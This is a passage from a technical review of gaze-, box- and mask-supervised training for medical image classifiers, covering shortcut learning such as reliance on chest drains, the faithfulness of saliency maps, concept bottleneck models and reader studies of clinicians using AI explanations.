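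Suppose that, around the time a radiologist says "left pneumothorax", they look at the top of the left lung for 0.5 seconds, the drain for 0.25 seconds and the top of the right lung for 0.5 seconds. Weighting by duration alone gives the left lung 40% of the weight. Now suppose a pneumothorax covers each of the two lung positions in 30% of other patients and the drain's position in 10%. Multiplying duration by frequency gives 0.15 for the left lung and 0.025 for the drain, and the right lung is excluded because the radiologist said "left". The left lung then gets 86% of the weight.

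The table gives results for 987 findings in 398 patients. Pointing accuracy is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the ellipse.

| Map | Pointing accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All gaze, weighted by duration | 0.406 | 0.201 |
| Usual location of the finding, without gaze | 0.504 | 0.274 |
| Gaze from 1.5 seconds before the sentence to its end | 0.621 | 0.277 |
| All four steps, from 3 seconds before the sentence | 0.789 | 0.355 |
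| Weights learned by a small network | 0.825 | 0.358 |

An ordinary gaze map located the finding less accurately than a map that marked the finding's usual place for every patient. This is a serious problem for any method that trains on complete gaze maps. However, gaze does contain information about the individual patient. Pointing accuracy fell by 0.28 when the researchers substituted gaze from other patients with the same finding and location words.

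The learned weights improved pointing accuracy only slightly over the four-step method (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.063), and the gain was not statistically significant when every patient counted equally. The four-step method also needs few drawings. Its pointing accuracy was still 0.778 with ellipses from a tenth of the 735 training patients, although the researchers used a larger set of ellipses to choose its settings. They have not yet trained an image classifier on these targets.

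### Predicting gaze alongside the diagnosis

One way to use gaze in training is to give the classifier a second output that predicts it:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × gaze error

Both outputs share the network's earlier layers, so the diagnosis output can also use patterns that help predict where radiologists look, such as the edge of the lung. Developers can delete the gaze output after training. However, this method does not force the diagnosis output to use those patterns, so the network can still rely on the drain.

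*Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification Using Gaze Data* (Saab and colleagues, 2021) used gaze as an auxiliary signal. Saab and colleagues recorded three radiologists reading 1,170 X-rays from the SIIM-ACR collection, 268 of which showed a pneumothorax, according to *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Ma and colleagues trained a network on the same images to predict gaze and diagnosis together. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.74 for a small vision transformer without gaze. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of gaze.

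In 2025, Riju and colleagues reported that a more elaborate form of gaze supervision raised AUROC by 4.4% and F1 by 13.3%. They used 2,877 X-rays with gaze recordings, 1,984 of them for training, and gave the gaze error a weight of 0.3. However, their classifier also learned from boxes and from the radiologists' dictated words, which often name the disease, so the gain may not carry over to a classifier that learns from images and labels alone.

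### Matching heat maps to gaze

Wang and colleagues used gaze the way other researchers use boxes in an explanation penalty. Their loss compares the network's class activation map with the gaze map, and it allows for noisy recordings. If M is the mean squared difference between the two maps, the added term is:

M / (2σ²) + ln σ

Training adjusts both σ and the network's weights, and the term is smallest when σ² equals M, the difference between the maps. If M is 0.04, the difference is multiplied by 1/(2 × 0.04), or 12.5; if M is 0.16, it is multiplied by only 3.1. The network therefore follows the gaze less closely when the two kinds of map generally disagree. All the images share one σ, so the formula cannot give less weight to a single bad recording.

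The task was to classify knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis. The next table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 test images when 100 or 200 of the training images also had boxes or gaze maps.

| Training images | Labels only | 100 boxes | 100 gaze maps | 200 boxes | 200 gaze maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.493 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.498 | 0.528 |
| 600 | 0.550 | 0.588 | 0.567 | 0.603 | 0.586 |
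| 800 | 0.591 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.617 |

Models trained with gaze always did at least slightly better than models trained on labels alone. Models trained with boxes were more accurate than those trained with gaze in six of eight comparisons. Wang and colleagues also measured how far the predicted grades were from the true ones. By that measure, gaze was better in three comparisons, boxes were better in two, and the other three showed no clear difference, so it is fair to call the two similar.

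The size of the benefit is less certain. Doubling the number of gaze maps lowered accuracy at 400 and 1,000 training images. For what appears to be the same network, with 1,000 training images and 100 gaze maps, the paper gives an accuracy of 0.649 in two places and 0.617 in another, so the gain over labels alone is either 0.033 or 0.001. Knee images also have fewer places to look than chest images, so their gaze maps are probably cleaner.

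### Hiding what the radiologist ignored

Ma and colleagues changed the input to a vision transformer instead of the loss, by removing the image patches that had received little attention from radiologists.

1. The software divides the image into 14 by 14 patches and shrinks the gaze map to the same grid.
2. It keeps the 49 patches with the most gaze, a quarter of the total, and sets the rest to zero.
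3. The transformer processes what is left.
4. Just before the last layer, the software adds the original patches back, so that the network does not lose the overall layout of the image.

The fourth step also brings back any drain that the mask had hidden, although only one layer can then make use of it.

On the 1,170 SIIM-ACR X-rays, the method raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.6% compared with the same transformer without gaze, but AUROC stayed at 0.74. A model that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be right about 77% of the time, so these accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The gains were larger on 410 mammograms that one radiologist had read. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.8%, or eight more correct answers out of 83, and AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

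Hiding three quarters of an image might help regardless of which patches remain, so the researchers also tried choosing the 49 patches from a network's own Grad-CAM heat map. This gave an accuracy of 82.4% and an AUROC of 0.64 on the X-rays, and 83.1% and 0.90 on the mammograms. Choosing patches by gaze gave higher accuracy and AUROC on both, which is good evidence that the radiologists' choice of patches mattered. But the X-ray AUROC was no better than with no mask.

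Ma and colleagues conclude that their method corrects shortcut learning, based mainly on heat maps that moved from the background to the breast tissue. They did not test it on pneumothorax patients without a drain. A hospital with no eye tracker would also have to give the network whole images, although it was trained on masked ones.

### Learning the order of inspection

Two models from 2026 also learn from the order in which radiologists looked. Lee, Jing and colleagues built GazeX on Qwen2-VL, a general model for images and text, and trained it on 2,442 REFLACX recordings. GazeX has 2 billion parameters. For each finding that a radiologist mentioned, the software takes the fixations from the previous 2.5 seconds, groups them into clusters and makes a short video with one frame per cluster and a final frame that shows them all. The full dataset has over 30,000 frames.

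GazeX is then trained to predict where the clusters for a finding lie, follow the videos, and put shuffled frames back in order. The researchers tested it on reports, questions and grounding, which means drawing a box around the finding that a phrase describes. On about 1,160 phrases with boxes, GazeX beat foundation models and CLIP-based models by an average of 42% in IoU and 60% in average precision. Average precision combines how many findings a model locates with how many of its boxes are right. GazeX roughly matched a model designed to learn from radiologists' boxes. It had also received further training for grounding, so the gain does not come from gaze alone.

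GazeX's ablations, which removed one training task at a time, do not isolate the effect of the gaze data either. Removing any of the three tasks made the reports less accurate, and removing the second or third had the largest effect, but each task also gives the model more practice with X-rays and findings. The comparison with Qwen2-VL also fails to isolate the effect of gaze data, because the researchers trained that model on boxes made from gaze as well. GazeX's predicted gaze positions had a correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists', against 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL. A cleaner test would keep the tasks and replace the gaze clusters with random positions or drawn boxes.

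GazeX also connects gaze with findings by timing alone. In the study by Lee, Go and colleagues, a similar time window put the map's highest point outside the ellipse 38% of the time, so some of GazeX's training targets are probably in the wrong place.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of gaze. Their model, GazeWorld, starts from MedCLIP's image network. It takes the patches of an X-ray in the order the radiologist first looked at them and predicts the network's internal values for each patch from the earlier ones. A second part predicts the patches the radiologist never looked at. Training used 2,729 gaze recordings, averaging 47 fixations each, and no diagnoses.

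The next table gives AUROC on three collections that supplied no gaze data. The models received no further training and chose the diagnosis whose text best matched the image. EGMA is an earlier model with the same starting network and gaze data, but it uses gaze as a map of where radiologists looked and ignores the order.

| Model | CheXpert, five findings | RSNA, pneumonia | SIIM-ACR, pneumothorax |
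|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| EGMA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GazeWorld, patches row by row | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GazeWorld, patches in random order | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GazeWorld, radiologists' order | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The extra training improved the starting network when it used the radiologists' order of inspection, but made it slightly worse when it used an artificial order. This is the best evidence so far that the order contains useful information, perhaps because radiologists often look next at the matching spot on the other side. An AUROC of 0.64 is still far too low for clinical use.

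When Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each model using all the SIIM-ACR labels, AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with GazeWorld, 0.91 with MedCLIP and 0.89 with EGMA. They did not repeat the artificial orders in this test or separate patients with drains from those without. On another sample from SIIM-ACR, a model that detected only drains would have scored 0.81, so GazeWorld's improvement may partly come from recognizing drains better.

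### Gaze and rare diseases

Radiologists usually look at the obvious problem first and notice incidental ones later. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2026) built *GazeLT* on the idea that late fixations might help with diseases that have few training images. They divided each eye-tracking recording into four equal periods and made separate gaze maps for each. In one example, the first two periods covered a partly collapsed area of lung and the last two covered a hiatal hernia, a much rarer finding. A teacher network learned to reproduce these maps. An ordinary ResNet-50 then learned from the labels and the teacher's internal values, and it needs no gaze data for new patients.

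The table compares GazeLT with the strongest method that doesn't use gaze, which retrains only the classifier's last layer to balance rare diseases against common ones. Common diseases had more than 1,000 training patients, and rare ones had fewer than 100. Each test set had the same number of cases of each disease.

| Test images | Method | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
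| NIH | Without gaze | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.300 |
| NIH | GazeLT | 0.404 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| MIMIC | Without gaze | 0.490 | 0.306 | 0.367 |
| MIMIC | GazeLT | 0.480 | 0.278 | 0.489 |

GazeLT was clearly better on rare diseases and slightly worse on common ones. The rare-disease scores on the NIH images are consistent with GazeLT getting 50 of 120 test images right and the other method getting 36. On MIMIC images with a realistic mix of diseases, GazeLT averaged 0.292 over all diseases, about the same as the 0.296 without gaze.

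It is unclear whether gaze produced the gain. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared several ways of using gaze, but they did not train the same teacher without it. When they did not divide the recordings into periods, average accuracy on the NIH images was 0.363, slightly below the 0.369 of the method without gaze. Two older gaze-based models scored under 0.10 on rare diseases. Dividing the recordings therefore seems to matter, but the researchers chose four periods by comparing results for two, four and eight on the test images, which favours their method.

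### Copying habits and misses

All of these methods may also teach a network to miss what radiologists miss. A 1981 study cited by Wang and colleagues found that radiologists' scanning strategies affected how often they missed lung nodules. The datasets also reflect the habits of very few people. EGD-CXR and the mammogram recordings each come from one reader, and most REFLACX images were each read by only one radiologist. Researchers cannot easily test whether a model has learned one person's habits, because the main part of REFLACX does not identify the reader.

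Some results suggest that radiologists' viewing habits affect models. When Ma and colleagues kept a single block of patches around the most-viewed point, accuracy on mammograms fell to 79.5%, below the 83.1% for the network without gaze. They suggest that their radiologist's gaze was too spread out for one block to capture. GazeX's viewing patterns also resembled those of some of its five radiologists more than others.

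However, most of these networks learn from diagnostic labels or reports as well as gaze, so they can still learn to use an area that readers tend to skip. GazeWorld also has to predict the patches that nobody looked at. Radiologists had nearly always looked in the right place, at least for the findings they reported. Lee, Go and colleagues found a fixation inside the ellipse in 99.5% of their test cases, but they studied only findings that the radiologist had mentioned, so the figure excludes any that the radiologist missed.

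Training on several readers could correct individual misses. In one example from Lee, Jing and colleagues, GazeX reported a hazy area behind the heart that only one of the five radiologists had mentioned. They also counted correct findings, using the radiologists' majority view as the right answer. GazeX made fewer errors than Qwen2-VL. It had nearly as many correct findings as three of the radiologists and more than a fourth. But by the majority rule, the hazy area behind the heart would count as a false alarm, and anything that most of the readers missed would count as absent. Researchers would need an independent reference, such as CT scans of the same patients, and an otherwise identical network trained without gaze to find out whether gaze training passes on radiologists' misses.

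## Whether region supervision makes predictions interpretable

Almost any classifier can mark a region on an X-ray, because software can compute a heat map from the trained network. But the region may not match a radiologist's mark, and the model may not have used it to make the prediction. Researchers call a region faithful if the model did use it. On the example X-ray, a box around the top of the left lung would match the radiologist's mark, but it would be faithful only if the pneumothorax score came from the trapped air inside the box. If the score came from the drain, the box would reassure a clinician about a prediction that had little to do with the lung.

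Clinicians may assume that heat maps accurately show what a model relied on. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described heat maps as essential for chest X-ray software. One said they boost confidence "because I can see what it saw".

Radiologists can mark where the disease is, so their boxes and masks can be used to train a network to highlight the same regions. They can't mark which pixels the network will use, so there is no similar target for training it to highlight the regions its prediction is actually based on, which is what faithfulness requires.

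### How a heat map can match the mask and hide the drain

In the earlier 2 by 2 heat map, the pleural edge and the drainage tube each had the value 2. Training with a penalty on heat outside the radiologist's box tends to lower the tube's value. But training can also reduce the penalty by moving information about the tube into the box, because each cell in the last grid is computed from a large part of the X-ray, not just the pixels directly beneath it.

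Suppose that after training, the cell at the top of the left lung has the value 4 and all the others are zero. The pleural line contributes 1 of this value, and the drain lower down, which earlier layers detected and passed along, contributes 3. With a weight of 1, the pneumothorax score is 4. The penalty is zero because all the heat lies inside the box, but erasing the drain from the X-ray would lower the score to 1.

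The heat map in this example describes the network's last step exactly, but Chapagai and colleagues point out that it only breaks the score down by location. It does not trace each cell's value back to the pixels that produced it. Penalties that compare whole images, such as ActDiff, are harder for a network to satisfy while relying on the drain, because scrambling the drain would change the cell's value.

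Researchers test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model by changing the image and checking whether the prediction changes. In a removal test, software blacks out pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's confidence. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as each further quarter of the pixels is removed. The area under this curve is 0.275. If the heatmap ranked the wrong pixels highest, confidence might drop to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. A smaller area indicates a more faithful heatmap. An insertion test starts with a black image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

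Insertion is more useful than deletion for finding a hidden shortcut. If a network needs both the pleural line and the drain to diagnose a pneumothorax, removing the line will lower its confidence, which makes a map that highlights only the line look faithful. But restoring the line alone will not bring the confidence back.

### How well heat maps from label-trained networks find disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight kinds of saliency map against the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax masks and the RSNA pneumonia boxes. They treated each pixel's saliency as a prediction that the pixel is diseased and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are diseased, and recall is the share of diseased pixels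 that the map marks.

The table compares the best and worst saliency methods with two alternatives. One is a separate network trained on radiologists' regions, and the other is the average of all regions in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
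| Average region | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI located disease better than the average region, which is the same for every patient. Grad-CAM, the method that most explanation penalties use, did no better than the average region on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia.

Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. A method passed if its new maps resembled the old ones less than the maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

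XRAI agreed best with the radiologists but did poorly on this basic test of faithfulness, failing on both. Its maps still located disease better with the trained weights than with random ones, so they contain some information about the network. But much of their shape must come from the X-ray itself, probably because XRAI divides the image along visible edges before ranking the pieces.

Later networks still fall well short of radiologists at locating disease. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 findings from CheXlocalize to check whether the hottest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area. It did for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point per finding were right 88.8% of the time. The DenseNet's results ranged by disease from 96.4% for enlarged hearts in images from the NIH to 5.3% for pleural thickening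 in images from Hanoi. The transformer's hottest point never fell on a pneumothorax in the NIH images.

A poor match between a heat map and a radiologist's annotation does not show whether the network or the map was wrong. The network may have used a drain that the map correctly highlighted, or it may have used the pleural line while the map highlighted the wrong place. A developer who rejects every model with poor maps could therefore reject a good one. Small findings and those with complicated outlines are especially hard to locate with heat maps, partly because the grids are coarse, and a pneumothorax is often both small and complicated in outline.

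Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease. But if that network runs beside an ordinary classifier, its outline doesn't explain the classifier's prediction. The link between outline and diagnosis is stronger if a fixed rule calculates the diagnosis from the outline, as Hooper and colleagues' pixel-counting rule does. The rule then uses only the outline, though the drain may still have influenced where the network drew it.

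Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested the link between map and prediction more directly by making subtle changes to chest X-rays. The changes lowered the AUROC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map. Experts had trouble telling which images had been changed. A map that shows only relative heat could stay the same if all the evidence weakened equally, but a clinician would still have no way of knowing from the X-ray or the map that the predictions had become worse.

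### Training heat maps with masks

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, measured agreement, faithfulness and accuracy in the same experiment. Their loss is:

cross-entropy + λ × (average heat outside the mask − average heat inside it)

CAMAL's penalty keeps pushing heat into the mask, while the more lenient penalty in *Learning To Focus* stops at zero. CAMAL also rewards a map for covering the whole lesion, not just its most distinctive part.

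Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on each of three image collections. Two contain photographs of pets and flowers, and the third contains breast ultrasound images that are normal or show a benign or malignant lesion. The table gives the ultrasound results, averaged over ten splits of the data into training and test images.

| Network | IoU of heat map and mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.14 → 0.34 | 80.1% → 84.1% |
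| ConvNeXt | 0.02 → 0.36 | 71.9% → 83.8% |
| EfficientNet | 0.13 → 0.37 | 83.3% → 85.6% |
| ViT | 0.04 → 0.44 | 70.3% → 82.3% |
| Swin | 0.09 → 0.38 | 85.3% → 87.8% |
| MaxViT | 0.03 → 0.39 | 89.0% → 89.6% |

Agreement rose sharply for every network. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for the two weakest networks but by less than 1 point for the strongest. On the photographs, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 8.7.

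Hundal and colleagues also trained the same networks to match rough regions produced by CLIP, the image and text model, rather than masks. On the ultrasound images, these networks' heat maps hardly overlapped the lesions, with an IoU of 0.02 to 0.03. Yet four of the six networks came within about 2 points of CAMAL's accuracy or exceeded it. A network can thus classify lesions about as well when its heat map misses them as when it covers them.

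Hundal and colleagues report that CAMAL improved faithfulness by over 35% compared with networks trained with CLIP's regions. Compared with ordinary training, however, it reduced the area under the removal curve by 13.6% and increased the area under the insertion curve by 6.4%. The insertion result is the better guide to whether the marked region is enough for the prediction.

These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence about medical shortcuts. The faithfulness figures combine results from the ultrasound images with those from the pets and flowers, and partly blacked-out images look unlike anything the networks saw in training. The accuracy tests used images from the same collections as the training images, so a shortcut would still have worked.

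On the ultrasound images, CAMAL made training between 1% and 61% slower, depending on the network. Calculating each image's heat map separately would take much longer, so the software adds up the scores of all the images in a batch and calculates the gradient of the total. Each image's internal values affect only its own score, so this gives the same maps in one pass.

### Whether a plausible map means a correct prediction

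A heat map could be useful even if it were imperfect, provided that odd-looking maps tended to accompany wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how plausible each map was with a ratio:

share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

The ratio is the chest's share of the heat divided by its share of the image area. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives a ratio of 1. The DenseNet's median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect positive predictions.

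Between 47% and 66% of positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect. The researchers built an error detector from the network's confidence and from how much its output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They calibrated it at the NIH, then added the heat-map ratio. This raised the detector's AUROC, which measures how well it separates correct from wrong predictions, by at most 0.011, even at the upper ends of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, the ratio lowered the AUROC of the DenseNet's detector by 0.023, because the relation between plausible maps and correct predictions had reversed.

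In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet's positive predictions reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heat maps reduced it only to 50%. At the NIH, choosing by heat map slightly increased this share, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Heat maps helped detect missed findings at the outside hospitals, but only after the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from each site.

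Grad-CAM passed the test with random weights for both networks, so a lack of connection to the network does not explain why its maps failed. Two other explanation methods also failed to identify errors consistently. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct prediction. A skin fold that looks like a pleural line, for example, would make the map highlight the edge of the lung. Even a perfectly faithful map would then look convincing, because it would highlight the region that caused the error without showing that the prediction was wrong.

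The ratio is a coarse measure, since a drain also lies inside the chest. But in Viviano and colleagues' experiments, closer agreement with masks did not reliably improve predictions either.

### Building the evidence into the prediction

A developer can also design the model so that the explanation is a step in its calculation, for example by scoring small patches of the image separately and adding up the scores. A drain in one patch then cannot affect the score of another. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* uses this approach for diabetic eye disease and draws boxes around the patches that contribute most to the diagnosis. Each box is as large as the area the network could use to score that patch.

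By design, these boxes show what the model used, but they may not match an expert's. If the model uses a drain, it will put a box around the drain. *MedicalPatchNet* applies a patch-based design to chest X-rays and trains it on image-level labels alone. Region annotations could be more valuable in such a model than in an ordinary network, because penalising the scores of patches outside the mask would stop the model from using them. The drawback is that the model cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the image, such as both lungs.

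*IAIA-BL* (2021) identifies the type of margin around a breast mass on a mammogram, then uses it to estimate whether the mass is malignant. A smooth, well-defined margin suggests a benign mass, while a spiculated margin, with spikes radiating outwards, suggests cancer. The network stores small parts of training images as prototypes of each margin type. It measures how closely each part of a new mass resembles the prototypes, combines the similarity scores, and shows the clinician which parts matched.

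The network learns suitable prototypes using detailed expert annotations on a small number of images, and the other images need only coarser labels. The detailed annotations mark the part of the margin that shows the margin's type, and training penalises a prototype that responds elsewhere. In one example, the blurred right side of a mass matched a prototype for indistinct margins, and the sharp left side matched prototypes for smooth margins.

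On 75 test masses, IAIA-BL had an AUROC for malignancy of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16, a standard network, and an estimated 0.91 for radiologists. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap (0.74 to 0.94 for IAIA-BL and 0.82 to 0.93 for VGG-16), so the test is too small to show whether IAIA-BL's design reduces accuracy.

The paper also shows a spiculated mass that the model classified as smooth. The explanation highlights a smooth section at the top and misses the spikes at the bottom. The highlighted area lies on the real margin, so the explanation might well pass a test of overlap with the mass. The explanation is useful because it identifies the sign as well as its location, which lets a clinician see that the model missed part of the margin. But the model measures similarity using its internal values, so two parts could match for a reason that a clinician can't see.

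### Named findings and what leaks through them

Concept bottleneck models, which diagnose from named findings alone, also make the explanation part of the calculation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested them on 36,369 knee X-rays and a set of bird photographs, and found their accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. Their named findings were also more accurate than those a simple classifier could extract from an ordinary network after training. Rafferty and colleagues' 2026 chest X-ray version outperformed a network that predicted diagnoses directly.

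A clinician can correct a finding and have the model recalculate the probability. In the earlier example, a patient with absent lung markings had a 62% probability of pneumothorax. If a radiologist sees that the markings are present and changes the finding to "no", the probability falls to about 2%. A heat map offers no comparable way to correct a prediction.

Findings make a prediction interpretable only if each finding means what its name says. Most networks pass on a probability for each finding instead of a yes or no, and tiny differences in that probability can contain other information. Suppose a network gives absent lung markings a probability of 0.70 when the patient has no chest drain and 0.72 when there is one. The last step subtracts 0.71 from this probability and multiplies the result by 200 to get the log odds of pneumothorax. The predicted probability of pneumothorax is then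 12% without a drain and 88% with one, though the clinician sees nearly the same finding in both cases. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding each finding to yes or no would remove this particular leak but also discard useful information about uncertainty.

Some models add unnamed values, called a residual, to make up for an incomplete list of findings, and leakage is a greater risk in these models. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tests for it, partly on knee X-rays, by changing the findings and the residual separately. Correcting the findings should improve the diagnosis, and introducing errors into them should worsen it. If wrong findings make little difference, the diagnosis probably depends on the residual instead. The experiments used between 0 and 64 residual values.

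Training can also give the named findings too little weight. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* and its successors, one version of the loss adds the weighted errors on the findings to the error on the diagnosis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) sets this weight to 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data, and states that its results depend heavily on this choice.

Even without leakage, the network usually learns a named finding from a yes-or-no label with no location. If most training patients with absent markings have a drain, the network can use the drain to predict "absent markings". The shortcut then affects the finding before the network makes the diagnosis, and the explanation still contains a medically sensible reason. Training with a box or mask for each finding would address this more directly than training with the name alone.

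Sometimes the list of findings contains the shortcut itself. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) predicts whether a chest X-ray is normal from 13 CheXpert findings, one of which is support devices. A clinician could at least see that such a model relied on a device and discount it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*, Yan, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for relevant clinical concepts to use as the findings. They report that this substantially improved classification on datasets with strong shortcuts, which suggests that named findings can improve reliability even without expert drawings. However, better classification does not show that each finding matches its name.

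### Reports that attach a box to each finding

Models that write radiology reports can name a finding and mark its location. PadChest-GR, the Spanish collection with boxes for the findings in each report, provides training examples for them. For the example X-ray, such a model would report a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and draw a box there.

Drawing a box for a sentence makes the sentence easier to check, because a clinician knows which edge of the lung to inspect. It also reveals some errors even when the sentence is correct, such as a box on the wrong side. But the box is another prediction and doesn't show how the model produced the sentence. If the model writes the sentence first and then draws the box, it can write "pneumothorax" because it detected a chest drain, then place the box where pneumothoraces usually occur.

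Written explanations have the same problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used a network that predicted a finding on a chest X-ray and then wrote an explanation based on the image and that prediction. The explanation could convincingly describe the finding's location and appearance even if the prediction was wrong. When a model's report links a sentence to a box on the image, developers could test the link by erasing the contents of the box and checking whether the model still writes the sentence.

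### What highlighted regions do to physicians' decisions

Kayser and colleagues measured how explanations affect people who read X-rays. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Participants read 80 X-rays apiece, each with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and judged whether it was present. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

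Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation could be fairly correct even when the suggestion was wrong, for instance if it pointed to a real abnormality but gave the wrong cause.

Kayser and colleagues found that overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation or both. Accuracy differed when they separated the cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the AI's suggestion. When a correct suggestion came with a poor heat map, or a wrong suggestion came with a good one, accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation. Written explanations alone made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and accuracy on those cases was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps. Heat maps and text together improved accuracy over no explanation when their quality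 matched the suggestion's, but Kayser and colleagues report the improvement as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. They judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both were equally accurate. They also took longer with explanations, spending 39.6 seconds per X-ray with heat maps and 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

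Other experiments also find that explanations add little benefit beyond the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a test with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

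*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. However, the radiologists had already seen the images by the second reading, and they never read them with the AI's prediction alone. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the prediction or the extra reading.

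The eye-disease study with patch-based boxes is better designed for this purpose. Six ophthalmologists graded images first without the model, then with its answer and confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes as well. The study reports gains in speed and accuracy, though at least three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper.

Wrong advice can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy even without a highlighted region. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. Highlighting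 a region might make this worse by encouraging physicians to accept advice without checking the rest of the image.

Training on masks could therefore both help and harm the same physician, because it should produce more accurate-looking regions when the diagnosis is right but may also do so when the diagnosis is wrong. In a hypothetical example, better regions raise a physician's accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the net gain is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 points. If it is right only 60% of the time at a new hospital, the physician loses 1 point. None of these reader studies compared explanations from the same network trained with and without masks, so the size of either effect is unknown.

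## Shortcuts that region annotations leave in place and how to test for them

A box or mask marks where the disease is, so it helps most with shortcuts elsewhere in the image, such as a side marker or most of a chest drain. It helps much less with cues that lie on the lesion, affect every pixel or come from the patient's age or sex. A network can also rely on the wrong feature within the marked region.

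### Cues on the lesion

Dermatologists photograph moles through a lighted magnifier, often with gel between the lens and the skin. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset that labels artefacts in these photographs, describes hairs as filaments that partly cover the lesion and gel bubbles as bright circles with sharp edges. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) points out that no outline can separate a lesion from an artefact lying on it. The melanoma network that Saab and colleagues trained in 2022 had a robust AUROC of only 0.73, even with exact masks.

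Hair alone is a weak cue. In about 4,000 skin photographs, *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) found hair in 48% of one diagnostic class and 43% of the other, so a model that detected only hair would have an AUROC of 0.52. Rulers appeared in 21% and 29%, which gives an AUROC of 0.54. But *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020) suggests that networks may combine several weak cues into a strong one. If a dataset had seven independent cues, each as informative as the rulers, a model that counted them would have an AUROC of 0.63.

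### Cues spread over the whole image

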